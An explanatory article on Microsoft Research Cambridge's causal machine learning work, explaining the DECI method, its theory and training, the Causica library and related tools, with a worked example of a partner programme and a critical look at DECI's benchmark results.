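# Causal machine learning at Microsoft Research Cambridge: DECI, Causica and the case for causal reasoning in decision-making AI

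## The Cambridge project and the problem it took on

Causal machine learning deals with what an action would bring about, rather than which things tend to occur together. From about 2021, a team under Cheng Zhang at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, built methods for estimating the effects of actions from records that weren't collected as part of an experiment, such as a company's sales history or a hospital's files. The team's main method, Deep End-to-end Causal Inference (DECI), infers from such records which variables cause which, then estimates the effect of changing one of them. An open-source library called Causica implements DECI.

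Microsoft Research's *Project Causica* describes its subject as "decision optimization" and its goal as a "veridical world model", meaning a model that correctly predicts the consequences of actions, including actions that nobody took. Ordinary prediction is not enough for this. A system trained on shop records can learn that people buy more ice cream in hot weather, but, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft is teaching computers to understand cause and effect* (2022) points out, the same pattern could just as easily lead it to recommend buying ice cream to warm the weather. As an example from Microsoft's own business, Zhang told TechRepublic that the company runs many engagement programmes for its partner firms and wanted to know which helps a partner grow most.

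### One table, two answers

In an invented example, a company offers the same programme to 200 partner firms, 100 large and 100 small. Eighty large firms and 20 small ones join. Without the programme, large firms grow by 10 percent on average and small ones by 2 percent. Firms that join grow by 1 percentage point more than others of their size.

| | Joined | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 80 firms, growth 11 | 20 firms, growth 10 |
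| Small firms | 20 firms, growth 3 | 80 firms, growth 2 |
| Average growth | 9.4 | 3.6 |

Firms that join grow by 5.8 points more than firms that don't. That gap is useful for predicting a firm's growth from its membership, because such a prediction relies only on observation, which means seeing that a variable has a certain value. But the company wants to know what would happen if it enrolled firms that would otherwise have stayed out. Enrolling them is an intervention, written do(x = a), which sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it.

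Whether 5.8 is also the answer to the company's question depends on the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes. Researchers in this field usually use graphs with no loops, called directed acyclic graphs, or DAGs. In the example, size and joining both affect growth, but the direction of the arrow between size and joining is uncertain. Large firms may have staff to spare for programmes, so that size influences joining. Or the company may have recorded size some time after the programme began, when joining had already helped firms become large.

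A structural equation model turns either graph into arithmetic. It has one equation for each variable, giving its value as a function of its direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) and a noise term that stands for everything else:

$$x_i = F_i(\text{parents of } x_i,\; z_i)$$

*Deep End-to-end Causal Inference* (Geffner, Antoran and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced DECI, uses a narrower form called the additive noise model, in which noise is added to a function of the variable's parents: $x_i = f_i(\text{parents of } x_i) + z_i$. The equation for growth in the example has this form and is the same under both graphs. Growth is 2, plus 8 if the firm is large, plus 1 if it joined, plus noise that averages zero.

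To simulate an intervention, one replaces the variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. If size influences joining, then forcing all 200 firms to join still leaves half of them large, and average growth is (11 + 3) / 2 = 7. Keeping all of them out gives (10 + 2) / 2 = 6, so the programme raises average growth by 1 point.

If the arrow instead runs from joining the programme to firm size, and nothing else influences who joins, then forcing every firm to join makes 80 percent of them large, for an average of 9.4. Keeping every firm out leaves 20 percent large, for an average of 3.6. The programme therefore raises the average by the full 5.8 points, 1 directly and 4.8 by turning small firms into large ones.

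Both results are average treatment effects (ATEs). An ATE is the mean difference in an outcome Y between two interventions on a treatment T:

$$\text{ATE}(a,b) = E[Y \mid do(T=a)] - E[Y \mid do(T=b)]$$

The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the same difference within a group of firms that share given characteristics. It matters most when the company can treat firms differently. If the programme added 3 points to small firms and nothing to large ones, the ATE under the first graph, where size influences joining, would be 1.5 points, but it would be sensible to enrol only the small firms. Geffner and colleagues estimate CATEs only for groups defined by characteristics that the treatment does not affect. This allows grouping by size under the first graph but not under the second, where joining changes a firm's size.

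More data of the same kind would not settle which graph is right, because both graphs can produce identical counts. One can start with the number of large firms and then set the share of each size that joins, or start with the number of firms that join and then set the share of large firms in each group, joiners and non-joiners. A fact from outside the table could settle it, such as a note that the company had recorded each firm's size before the programme opened.

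Some causes may also be unrecorded. For example, ambitious managers might be both keener on programmes and better at making firms grow. Ambition would then be a latent confounder, an unrecorded common cause of two recorded variables, and neither 1 nor 5.8 would be a reliable estimate.

The usual solution is a randomised experiment, which businesses call an A/B test. If a coin flip decides who joins, neither size nor ambition can influence joining, and the raw gap between the groups estimates the ATE without anyone drawing a graph. Zhang told TechRepublic that her team was trying to replace such tests. She argued that they are often expensive and slow, are impossible to run in some settings, and show which treatment is better for a population but not for each individual. The last point is a little strong, because an analyst with enough participants can also break down a randomised test by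 recorded characteristics, and a CATE is itself an average over a group. The complaint about cost and feasibility is harder to answer. But as Geffner and colleagues acknowledge, any causal conclusion from records needs assumptions that cannot be tested using those records.

### Why the two halves were hard to join

Research on these problems had developed in two separate fields. Causal inference estimates the size of an action's effect, usually assuming the causal graph is known. Causal discovery tries to work out the graph from data. A company with a table of partner records and no agreed graph needs both. It could try running a discovery method first and feeding the resulting graph to an inference method.

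Inference has two steps, identification and estimation. Identification rewrites a quantity that involves do(·) as one that can be estimated from the observed data. If size influences joining, for instance, the analyst can use a standard rule called the back-door criterion, comparing joiners with non-joiners of the same size and then averaging over the sizes. Estimation is the statistical work of computing that average. Identification depends on the graph. If joining instead influenced size, the same adjustment would wrongly remove 4.8 of the 5.8 points. So an inference method generally needs one graph, or equivalent assumptions, before it can start.

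Discovery methods often cannot supply a single DAG. Many of them look for patterns of statistical dependence or search for the graphs that fit the data best. When several graphs fit equally well, they return a partly directed graph, in which some links have no arrowhead. In the partner example, all three variables depend on one another, so such a method would draw three lines without arrowheads, which could represent six different DAGs. In three of the six, growth comes before joining and the programme's effect on growth is zero. In two the effect is 5.8, and in one it is 1. This output doesn't determine which DAG an inference method should use to estimate the effect.

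The difficulty grows quickly with the number of variables. Three variables allow 25 different DAGs, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. One Bayesian response is to give each possible graph a probability based on the data, known as a posterior over graphs, and carry that uncertainty into later calculations. Geffner, Antoran and colleagues note in *Deep End-to-end Causal Inference* (2024), the journal version of the DECI paper, that earlier work of this kind had mostly used linear models, where the mathematics is tractable.

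A second mismatch was that most discovery algorithms find arrows but do not learn the equations behind them. To estimate effects, an analyst has to fit a separate model, whose assumptions may contradict those of the discovery algorithm. Geffner and colleagues credit two 2021 papers, by Guo and Perković and by Jung and colleagues, with relaxing the requirement for a fully known graph. Both methods still need a partly directed graph as input, and they either assume that the data can determine the effect or return a set of possible effects. Real tables are also harder to analyze because they have missing entries and mix numbers with categories.

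The Cambridge team's answer was end-to-end causal inference, which does discovery and inference from the same data without being given the graph. A user supplies the records and a causal question, and a single model returns both the graph and the effect. Zhang told TechRepublic that she thought hers was the first team in the world to combine causal discovery, causal inference and deep learning. Geffner and colleagues present the combination as new, but they cite earlier discovery methods that use neural networks and a 2020 method from Pawlowski and colleagues that uses deep learning for causal questions once the graph is known.

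### From the next question to the next action

Before it turned to causes, the project worked on missing information and what it costs to obtain. A doctor can order more tests before making a diagnosis, and each test may improve the decision but takes time and money. To manage that trade-off, *EDDI* (Ma, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2018), a paper with Zhang as senior author, proposed estimating how much each unmeasured item would be expected to reveal about the thing one wants to know, then picking the most informative item next. In the conference version (Ma, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2019), the method cut costs at the same quality of decision on several benchmarks and in two health-care applications.

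By late 2019 this work was called Minimum Data AI. In Microsoft Research's *Icebreaker* (2019), Zhang and Sebastian Tschiatschek extended it to the stage before a model exists, when there is little or no training data and each entry costs money to collect. Their system was more accurate than several alternatives on MIMIC, a large public medical dataset, and used less training data.

The project then became Project Azua, which led to a product, a programming interface called Next Best Question. *Using AI to know which question to ask, and when to ask it* (Inchiosa, 2021) described the interface using the example of an online car insurance form. After each answer the software recalculates which remaining question would be most informative and how much the answer would be worth. The insurer can stop asking once that value drops below a threshold, before the applicant gives up. The interface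 was already in use for customised student quizzes.

Zhang calls this kind of problem the "best next question", meaning which piece of information to gather to judge something correctly. The "best next action" is what to do to improve something, such as which lesson to give a student or which treatment to give a patient. The two problems require different mathematics. Asking applicants their age does not change it, so a model of how answers are correlated is enough to choose the question. A lesson or treatment is meant to change the person who receives it, so choosing one well requires predicting the result of an intervention.

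The turn to actions became public in February 2022 with the first DECI paper. According to Causica's page on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, the software later split, with Causica taking over "interventional" decision making while the "observational" kind stayed in the Azua code. The project also took the name Causica, probably after DECI appeared, since Microsoft documentation presents DECI as a technology of Project Azua. The project's web address still contains the old name.

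Zhang led the work as a research manager. Tomas Geffner of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Javier Antorán of the University of Cambridge and Adam Foster of Microsoft Research were equal first contributors to the DECI paper. Geffner and Antorán worked on it during internships or residencies at Microsoft. Chao Ma, the first author of EDDI, and Wenbo Gong both joined Microsoft after doctorates in machine learning at Cambridge and worked on DECI from its first version. Two other co-authors, Emre Kiciman and Amit Sharma, belong to Microsoft's wider causality group. Joel Jennings, Agrin Hilmkil and Meyer Scetbon had joined the author list by the time the journal version appeared in June 2024.

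Zhang has since left Microsoft Research Cambridge, where she spent more than six and a half years, according to the Ellison Institute of Technology's *Dr Cheng Zhang*. She then managed research on reasoning and agents at Meta, in the group that became its Superintelligence Lab. She is now a director of research at the Ellison Institute, which works closely with the University of Oxford. Her team builds foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks.

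It is less clear what remains in Cambridge. Microsoft Research's *Project Causica* (2020) page, last edited in April 2026, still lists the project as active, with a core team of seven that includes Ma, Gong, Hilmkil and Scetbon, but their recent papers suggest a move to other work. Ma and Scetbon were still publishing on causal methods with Zhang in 2024, but the 2025 papers that Microsoft Research lists for Ma, Gong and Scetbon are all with Edward Meeds and without Zhang. One of these papers, *SWAN*, is about training large language models with an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights) that keeps no running record of earlier adjustments.

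That fits the current programme of the lab's machine learning group. Microsoft Research's *Machine Intelligence* lists four lines of work, none of them causal: reasoning in generative AI, memory in language models, efficiency (including new optimisers) and diffusion language models. Someone still maintains Causica, and version 0.4.6 appeared on PyPI in October 2026, but the researchers who built it seem to have moved most of their effort to language models.

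## How DECI works and how Causica runs it

DECI starts from the additive noise model and leaves two parts of it blank, the graph and the functions. For all variables at once, the model is

$$x = f_G(x) + z$$

Here x is one row of the table (one partner firm, for example), z is that row's noise, and f_G computes each variable from its parents in the graph G. The software stores G as a grid of zeros and ones, where $G_{j,i} = 1$ means an arrow runs from variable j to variable i. Training estimates the graph, the functions and the noise distribution together.

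### Scoring a candidate graph

Rearranging the equation gives z = x − f_G(x), so a candidate graph and its functions are enough to recover the noise in every row by subtraction. In the partner example, a large firm that joined and grew by 12.5 percent has a predicted growth of 11 and a noise of 1.5. A candidate scores well if the recovered noises are probable ones. With D variables, the score of one row is

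$$p(x \mid G) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p_{z_i}\big(x_i - f_i(x)\big)$$

Geffner and colleagues build each function from two neural networks, ℓ and ζ:

$$f_i(x) = \zeta_i\Big(\sum_{j} G_{j,i}\, \ell_j(x_j)\Big)$$

Every variable passes through the network ℓ, the graph entry switches its contribution on or off, and the network ζ turns the sum into a prediction. Changing the graph therefore changes which inputs count without rebuilding the networks. DECI trains one ℓ and one ζ for all D variables, rather than a separate pair for each, which would require 2D networks. Both ℓ and ζ have two hidden layers of 128 units and take as input a learned vector that identifies the variable being processed.

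DECI can model the noise in two ways. The simpler way uses Gaussian noise, with a variance learned for each variable. The other passes Gaussian noise through a learned, invertible curve called a spline, so the noise can be lopsided or have heavy tails. Each variable has its own spline because the model requires the noise terms to be independent of one another.

### A penalty for loops

Nothing so far prevents a graph with loops. DECI discourages them with a penalty that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018 for NOTEARS, an earlier discovery method:

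$$h(G) = \mathrm{tr}\big(e^{G \circ G}\big) - D$$

The symbol ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, so G∘G equals G when the entries are zeros and ones. The exponential of a matrix is the series I + G + G²/2! + G³/3! + …, and the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry of Gᵏ is the number of routes that follow k arrows from one node back to itself. A graph without loops has no such routes, so only I contributes to the trace. The trace is then D, and h is 0.

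With two variables and a single arrow, G² is already zero:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e^{G} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = 2 - 2 = 0$$

If arrows run both ways, every even power of G is I and adds to the trace:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = 2\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2!} + \tfrac{1}{4!} + \dots\Big) - 2 = e + e^{-1} - 2 \approx 1.09$$

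The attraction of h is that it is smooth. An optimiser can follow its slope towards loop-free graphs, with no need to check graphs one at a time. DECI puts it into the prior, the probability that each graph has before the data count:

$$p(G) \propto \exp\big(-\lambda_s \lVert G \rVert_F^2 - \rho\, h(G)^2 - \alpha\, h(G)\big)$$

The term $\lVert G \rVert_F^2$ is the number of arrows. Geffner and colleagues set λ_s to 5, so each extra arrow divides a graph's prior probability by e⁵, or about 148. An arrow is worth adding if it raises the log-likelihood of the whole table by more than 5, which is easy when the table has thousands of rows.

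### Training

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the data summed over every possible graph, but there are too many graphs. DECI therefore uses variational inference, which approximates the true posterior over graphs by fitting a simpler distribution, q. This distribution gives each possible arrow a probability, calculated by multiplying the probability that the arrow exists by the probability that it points that way. For any pair of variables, the two direction probabilities add up to 1.

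The quantity that training maximises is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\mathrm{ELBO} = E_{q(G)}\Big[\log p(G) + \sum_n \log p(x^n \mid G)\Big] + H(q)$$

The expectation favours graphs that fit the rows and have few arrows and no loops, while the entropy H(q) favours spreading probability over several graphs. The ELBO never exceeds the log-probability of the data, and the gap between them measures how far q is from the true posterior. Raising the ELBO therefore improves both the functions and the graph probabilities. In each step, the software samples graphs from q, scores them, and adjusts the functions and probabilities. Yes-or-no draws aren't differentiable, so the software uses a smooth approximation (the Gumbel-softmax trick) when it computes gradients.

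The weights on the loop penalty start low, at ρ = 1 and α = 0, and rise in rounds of up to 6,000 steps. If the average penalty has fallen by more than 35 percent over a round, α increases by ρ times the remaining penalty. Otherwise, ρ increases tenfold. The procedure allows up to 100 rounds, and both weights can reach 10¹³, which makes the probability of a graph with a loop practically zero.

This fits poorly with the form of q, which draws every arrow independently. Suppose a link between two variables is certain but its direction is 60–40. Independent draws would then include both arrows 24 percent of the time and neither arrow another 24 percent. Once loops are heavily penalised, q can avoid them only by ruling out one of the two directions, even if the data don't favour either. Based on the published formula, DECI should therefore represent uncertainty about whether an arrow exists more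 easily than uncertainty about its direction.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 in the DECI paper shows that, under its assumptions and in the limit of unlimited data, any solution that maximises the ELBO puts all of its probability on the true graph, and the fitted model reproduces the true distribution of the data.

Two of the assumptions concern the graph. Minimality means that deleting any arrow would leave a graph that cannot account for the dependences in the data. Structural identifiability means that no other graph, whatever functions the model gives it, produces the same distribution. Geffner and colleagues assumed both in their 2022 preprint. In the 2024 version, they derive them from conditions on the functions, which must be three times differentiable, not constant in any of their inputs, and not invertible. The noise must have a differentiable density.

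Two of the small synthetic datasets that accompany the paper show why the shape of a function can reveal causal direction. In one, X₂ is half of X₁ plus Gaussian noise, scaled so that both variables have a variance of 1. Swapping the variables gives an equation of the same form, so no amount of data can show which is the cause. In the other, X₂ is a bell-shaped function of X₁ plus noise, so X₂ is high only when X₁ is near zero and low when X₁ is far from zero on either side. An equation that predicts X₁ from X₂ can do no better than predict zero everywhere, and its errors are small when X₂ is high and large when X₂ is low. An additive noise model assumes that the errors don't depend on the cause, so the data fit only if X₁ causes X₂.

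The bell curve is non-invertible, because two inputs can give the same output. The theorem in the journal version requires non-invertibility, so it does not cover growth that rises steadily with firm size. The causal direction may still be recoverable in such cases. For example, a straight line with exponential noise is identifiable.

The remaining assumptions are about the match between model and world:

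- Correct specification requires that some setting of DECI's parameters reproduces the true distribution. Neural networks can approximate almost any continuous function, which helps, but they cannot repair the wrong kind of noise. If growth varies more among large firms than among small ones, its noise depends on size and the additive form is wrong.
- There must be no latent confounders.
- The likelihood must be regular, meaning that the average size of the log-likelihood is finite for every graph and parameter setting. This depends on the tails of the noise, and it is the easiest of the three to check.

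The first of the proof's two steps leaves out q and concerns the single graph and set of functions with the highest likelihood. As the number of rows grows without limit, the average log-likelihood of any candidate converges to its expected value. The inequality log t ≤ t − 1 shows that this value cannot exceed that of the true distribution. A candidate that equals it must have the true distribution and therefore, by identifiability, the true graph.

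The other step reintroduces q. Divided by the number of rows N, the ELBO is the average log-likelihood under q minus 1/N times the distance between q and the prior. That distance is finite, because there are finitely many graphs and the penalty weights are bounded, so the second term goes to zero as N grows. The remaining term is an average over graphs, weighted by q, and no graph can score higher than the true one. The average reaches its maximum only if q puts all its weight on the true graph.

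Geffner and colleagues do not prove that training finds the maximum, or show how many rows it takes to get close. They checked the trend on a simulated problem with 16 variables and 64 arrows. As the training set grew from 1,000 rows towards a million, the entropy of q fell, so DECI was settling on fewer graphs, though this is not evidence that it was settling on the right one.

DECI accepts categorical variables and missing entries, which are common in real tables, but its identifiability guarantee does not cover either. For a categorical variable, DECI drops the additive noise that the identifiability argument relies on and has the network output a probability for each category. For missing entries, it assumes they are missing at random and adds a network that uses the recorded part of a row to propose a Gaussian distribution for the rest. The proof covers only complete rows. If the Gaussian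 distribution is wrong, every incomplete row adds some error to the ELBO, and unlike the influence of the prior, this error does not fade as rows accumulate.

### From a fitted model to an effect

Once trained, DECI estimates effects by simulation. It samples a graph from q, deletes every arrow into the treated variable, fixes that variable at the chosen value, draws fresh noise and computes the other variables in causal order. Repeating this for the comparison value and subtracting the mean outcomes gives the ATE. The published experiments used 1,000 sampled graphs with two simulated rows each. Simulation avoids the choice of adjustment variables that the back-door criterion requires. But it also returns an estimate when the records contain no similar cases. If no small firm had ever joined the programme, DECI would still simulate small firms joining, purely by extrapolation.

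Estimating a CATE takes one more step. If size were a count of employees, hardly any simulated firm would have exactly 250, so there would be almost nothing to average. DECI therefore fits the simulated rows with a surrogate regression, a simple curve that predicts the outcome from the group characteristic. It fits one curve for each of the two interventions and takes the difference between the curves at 250 employees. Each sampled graph needs its own pair of curves, so the experiments used only ten graphs, with 10,000 simulated rows for each. A graph with a 5 percent probability would be absent from about 60 percent of such sets.

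The last step is to average over the sampled graphs. In one synthetic dataset, the posterior probability was 0.6 for the correct graph and 0.4 for one with some wrong arrows. The CATE was 2.32 under the correct graph and 1.12 under the other, for an average of 1.84. Including the wrong graph happened to bring the estimate closer to the true value of 2.0, because the correct graph's estimate was too high and the wrong graph's was too low.

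The partner programme is a less comfortable case. Suppose that the posterior gives 0.6 to the graph in which size influences joining, where the effect is 1 point, and 0.4 to the graph in which joining influences size, where it is 5.8. The averaged effect is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 5.8 = 2.92$$

which is true under neither graph. Geffner and colleagues chose the average because it minimises the expected squared error, and they add that the best summary depends on the application. If enrolling a firm costs the equivalent of 2 points of growth, a company that cares only about the expected return should go ahead on the strength of 2.92. It should also know that it will probably lose money, since the likelier graph puts the benefit at 1. The two separate figures are more useful to it than the average, not least because they show how much it would gain from finding out when someone recorded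 the firms' sizes.

The 0.6 could not have come from the records. Both graphs connect all three variables to one another, so neither implies any conditional independences, and only assumptions about functional form could distinguish them. But joining is a yes-or-no variable, as is size in this table. The theorem therefore does not cover the disputed arrow, and category probabilities fit the counts equally well in either direction. Both graphs also have three arrows, so the prior gives them equal probability. An exact posterior would split evenly between the two, for an average of 3.4, and any tilt towards one graph would have to come from outside knowledge or an accident of training.

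### Causica

Causica is the Python library that implements DECI. A user supplies a table of records and specifies the treatment, the values to compare and the outcome. Causica returns the probability of each arrow in the causal graph and an estimate of the effect. The project's PyPI page recommends starting with a notebook that works through a sales example. Users can also train a model from the command line, with one configuration file for the model and one for the data. The main modelling choice is between Gaussian and spline noise. According to the page, the spline version helps most when the noise has heavy tails, where the Gaussian version may overfit to outliers, but it can take longer to train.

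Users who already know the graph can skip discovery by removing the terms for q from the training objective and replacing the sampled graph with their own. DECI then learns only the functions. Users can also supply partial knowledge. Kıcıman, Dillon and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal AI Suite for Decision-Making*, give DECI a matrix of constraints that rules out certain arrows, and the DECI paper describes a softer option, a prior that makes expected arrows more probable without requiring them. In the partner example, a single constraint that joining cannot change recorded size would remove the second graph and lower the estimate from 2.92 to 1.

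Causica's maintainers rewrote the library heavily and removed two extensions of DECI, Rhino for time series and DDECI for latent confounders. On the PyPI page for version 0.3.6, they said they would restore both. The same wording appears on the page for version 0.4.6, whose files carry a signature dated 8 October 2026. Anyone who needs either model has to use the older code, which is still available.

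The main additions since then, according to the release notes on PyPI, have been a module for generating random synthetic causal models in version 0.4.0, and then packages for later research models named FiP, AVID and Cond-FiP. The notes for versions 0.4.2 to 0.4.5 don't mention DECI. The first version on PyPI, 0.0.0, also contained research code, for the team's papers at ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference. The team seems to have used Causica as much to publish research code as to offer a product for analysts.

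### Microsoft's other causal tools

Causica is one of a set of four open-source tools. *Update on Microsoft causal open-source libraries*, presented by Dillon, Zhang and colleagues at a Microsoft community workshop, introduced DECI and ShowWhy as the newcomers beside DoWhy and EconML. DoWhy takes a causal graph, works out how to identify an effect and tests the result. EconML specialises in estimating effects, especially those that differ between individuals, and provides confidence intervals. ShowWhy gives people who don't write code a visual interface to such methods. DoWhy and EconML had by far the most users, with more than 1.5 million downloads by late 2022. That year, DoWhy moved to PyWhy, an independent organisation governed by its community.

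Kıcıman and colleagues use the libraries together on a simulated software company with 10,000 business customers. The company wants to know which of its efforts, such as technical support or discounts, raise revenue. Causica finds the causal graph under three constraints: revenue causes nothing else, some company attributes have no causes among the other variables, and the efforts do not cause one another. DoWhy uses the graph to recommend adjusting for every candidate confounder except one, which is not a confounder according to the graph. EconML then estimates the effect of technical support for different kinds of customer. Causica can make this estimate instead.

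This arrangement again separates discovery from inference, which DECI was meant to combine. In the example code, Causica passes DoWhy a single graph, so the estimation ignores any uncertainty about the arrows. However, DoWhy offers checks that DECI lacks. It can replace the treatment with a placebo, add a random common cause, re-estimate the effect on part of the data, or test whether the data show the independences that the graph implies. Kıcıman and colleagues call its refutation tests necessary but not sufficient, because a wrong graph can pass them. In the partner example, both graphs would pass the independence test because neither implies any independence to check.

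The two Microsoft descriptions also differ on how much people must contribute. Causica's page describes the aim as automating causal decisions from "existing observational data alone". Kıcıman and colleagues, who include Zhang and five other contributors to DECI, write that valid causal analysis needs human expertise to supply reasonable assumptions. They report that analysts and domain experts often struggle to express what they know in a form the software can use.

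## How well DECI performs and where its assumptions fail

The expertise that Kıcıman and colleagues ask for would matter less if DECI could find the right graph on its own. Geffner and colleagues ran more than a thousand experiments, some to score the graphs DECI found and others to score its estimates of effects. They claimed "superior performance" over other methods in an early abstract, but in later versions they called the performance "competitive", which fits the results better.

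### Finding the arrows

Most of the discovery tests use simulated data, because the true graph is known. Geffner and colleagues generated random graphs of 16 or 64 variables, with either as many arrows as variables or four times as many, and drew 5,000 rows from each. The functions were random curves, and the noise was Gaussian, either left as it was or distorted by a random neural network. They also used two biological datasets, one with simulated activity levels for 20 genes (400 rows) and one with real measurements of 11 proteins in human cells (800 rows).

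The team compared DECI with methods that included the PC algorithm, an older method that infers the graph from conditional independence tests, and linear and nonlinear versions of NOTEARS. One score measured whether a method linked the right pairs of variables, and another measured whether it got the direction of the links right. With non-Gaussian noise, DECI did best on both scores, and it still did well after the team deleted 30 percent of the training entries. The spline version of DECI did better than the Gaussian version on this data, but the two did about equally well when the noise was Gaussian.

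The protein dataset is the only one in the paper with no simulated or hidden values. It tests whether DECI finds the right arrows in the causal graph, but not how well it estimates the sizes of effects.

### From graph to effect

The team tested effect estimation on 27 datasets. Twelve came from random graphs. Thirteen came from CSuite, a set of small simulated problems that the team built by hand to test particular difficulties. Each CSuite problem has 2 to 12 variables and 2,000 training rows. The other two datasets, IHDP and Twins, are partly real.

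The team compared 12 combinations of a graph source and an estimator. The graph came from DECI, PC or the simulation, and the estimate came from DECI or one of two DoWhy methods, one linear and one nonlinear. When PC left edges undirected, the team averaged over every graph consistent with its output. They ranked the combinations on each dataset by the error in the average treatment effect, with 1 as the best.

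| Source of graph | Estimator | Mean rank over 27 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DECI, spline noise | DECI | 6.04 ± 0.68 |
| DECI, Gaussian noise | DECI | 6.26 ± 0.60 |
| DECI, spline noise | DoWhy, nonlinear | 6.63 ± 0.66 |
| PC | DoWhy, nonlinear | 7.54 ± 0.45 |
| PC | DoWhy, linear | 8.87 ± 0.41 |
| True graph | DECI, Gaussian noise | 3.74 ± 0.47 |
| True graph | DECI, spline noise | 4.19 ± 0.56 |
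| True graph | DoWhy, linear | 4.87 ± 0.58 |
| True graph | DoWhy, nonlinear | 5.20 ± 0.71 |

DECI with spline noise ranks best among the methods that have to find the graph. It ranks 1.5 places above the better PC pairing, a little under two standard errors assuming the two ranks are independent. Its lead over DECI's own graph paired with DoWhy's nonlinear estimator is too small to mean much.

DECI ranks about two places higher when it is given the true graph, which suggests that discovery is the weaker half of the method. On CSuite, the true graph lowered the error of spline DECI in 11 of 13 problems, sometimes by a very large amount, but on the random graphs it did so in only 7 of 12, little better than chance. Something else must limit accuracy on the random graphs, perhaps the fitted functions, although some of this is probably noise because each dataset had at most five runs.

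DECI has a clearer advantage in speed. Its running time stayed roughly constant as the graphs grew, while several rivals exceeded the one-day limit. On one type of graph with 16 variables and 64 arrows, DoWhy's linear estimator finished no runs when paired with DECI's graph.

IHDP and Twins are closer to real use. IHDP has records of 747 infants from a randomised trial of home visits by specialists. The outcomes are simulated, so every child has both a treated and an untreated outcome. Researchers removed the treated children of non-white mothers so that the treated and untreated groups were no longer comparable. Spline DECI had an error of 0.090, against 0.187 for Gaussian DECI and for both PC pairings. Geffner and colleagues infer that spline DECI also found the right graph, because its error was almost the same (0.087) when they supplied the graph. This is weak evidence, since different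 graphs can give similar effects, and they describe the true graph as unknown in their appendix.

The Twins dataset records real deaths among low-weight American twins. The "treatment" is being the heavier twin, and the method is given data on only one twin per pair. Spline DECI's error was 0.022, but several other combinations had 0.025, so the dataset barely distinguishes them.

### Where the graph decides the answer

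The CSuite results show more clearly what goes right and wrong. These are the median errors over 20 runs for four of the problems, using spline noise for DECI and the nonlinear estimator for DoWhy:

| Problem | DECI alone | DECI graph, DoWhy estimate | PC graph, DoWhy estimate | True graph, DECI estimate | True graph, DoWhy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large backdoor | 0.031 | 0.232 | 1.690 | 0.035 | 0.241 |
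| Weak arrows | 0.189 | 0.064 | 1.108 | 0.128 | 0.015 |
| Nonlinear Simpson | 1.997 | 1.994 | 1.994 | 0.531 | 0.597 |
| Mixed Simpson | 1.765 | 1.771 | 0.723 | 0.013 | 0.022 |

"Large backdoor" has nine variables and many valid sets of variables to adjust for. Replacing PC's graph with DECI's cuts the error from 1.690 to 0.232, and then replacing DoWhy's estimator with DECI's cuts it to 0.031, so most of the gain comes from discovery. DoWhy adjusts for as many variables as the graph permits, which is valid here but makes the estimate noisy. DECI uses simulation, so it doesn't have to choose which variables to adjust for, and it does as well as it would with the true graph.

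The second advantage reverses on the "Weak arrows" dataset, which has many weak causes that all need adjusting for. There, DoWhy produces a better estimate from DECI's graph than DECI does. Geffner and colleagues suspect that the neural network DECI shares among all the variables performs poorly on a dense graph of weak links.

"Nonlinear Simpson" is named after Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship reverses once one accounts for a third variable. Ignoring the confounder here makes a treatment that raises the outcome appear to lower it, or the reverse, whereas ignoring firm size in the partner example only inflates the programme's effect. A fourth variable correlates strongly with the outcome, but adjusting for it would be a mistake. All eight combinations that had to find the graph had a median error of about 2.0, compared with 0.40 to 0.85 for the four that were given it.

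This happened even though the graph is identifiable in theory. DECI scored about 0.9 for finding the links and 0.65 for their directions. Those scores would be respectable in a discovery test, but a wrong arrow at an important point in the graph was enough to ruin the estimate. The errors also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.08, so training DECI twice could give an analyst very different answers.

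"Mixed Simpson", the problem most like the partner programme, has the same graph, with a yes-or-no treatment and a confounder with three categories. DECI did worse than PC on it, but had almost no error when given the true graph. Geffner and colleagues report a significant drop in performance on this problem in their appendix. In their main text, they say that performance did not degrade severely with discrete variables, which is true of only some of their discrete problems.

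Since direction is the weak point, a user who knows the order in which things happen can help. *Learning Structural Causal Models from Ordering* (Le, Do and Tran, 2025) presents a method that learns the equations from the data and a causal order of the variables, without the full graph. The user has to get the order right, and the method still assumes that there are no latent confounders.

### Do the simulations give the answer away?

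Simulated data can contain clues to the causal graph that real data lacks. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed that in typical simulations a variable's variance tends to grow along the causal order, because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds its own noise. Sorting variables by variance can then recover much of the graph. In *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for causal graph discovery*, Kaiser and Sipos (2021) made the related criticism that the output of NOTEARS depends on the units of measurement.

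A two-variable case shows how. Suppose X₂ = X₁ + noise, where X₁ and the noise each have a variance of 1, so X₂ has a variance of 2. Linear NOTEARS prefers the graph that leaves the smallest total of unexplained variance:

- With the true arrow, the total is 1 for X₁ plus 1 for X₂, or 2.
- With the arrow reversed, it is 2 for X₂ plus 0.5 for X₁, or 2.5.

NOTEARS picks the true arrow. Recording X₂ in units twice as large halves its values and reduces its variance to 0.5. The totals become 1.25 for the true arrow and 1 for the reversed one, so NOTEARS now picks the reversed arrow, although the causal relationship has not changed.

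DECI is partly protected against changes of units because it learns a separate noise variance for each variable. With Gaussian noise, its score depends on the product of the unexplained variances, not their sum. The products are 1 × 1 and 2 × 0.5 in the original units, and 1 × 0.25 and 0.5 × 0.5 in the new units, so the two directions tie both times, as they should for linear data with Gaussian noise. Training might still be sensitive to scale, since the optimiser does not start from a neutral point.

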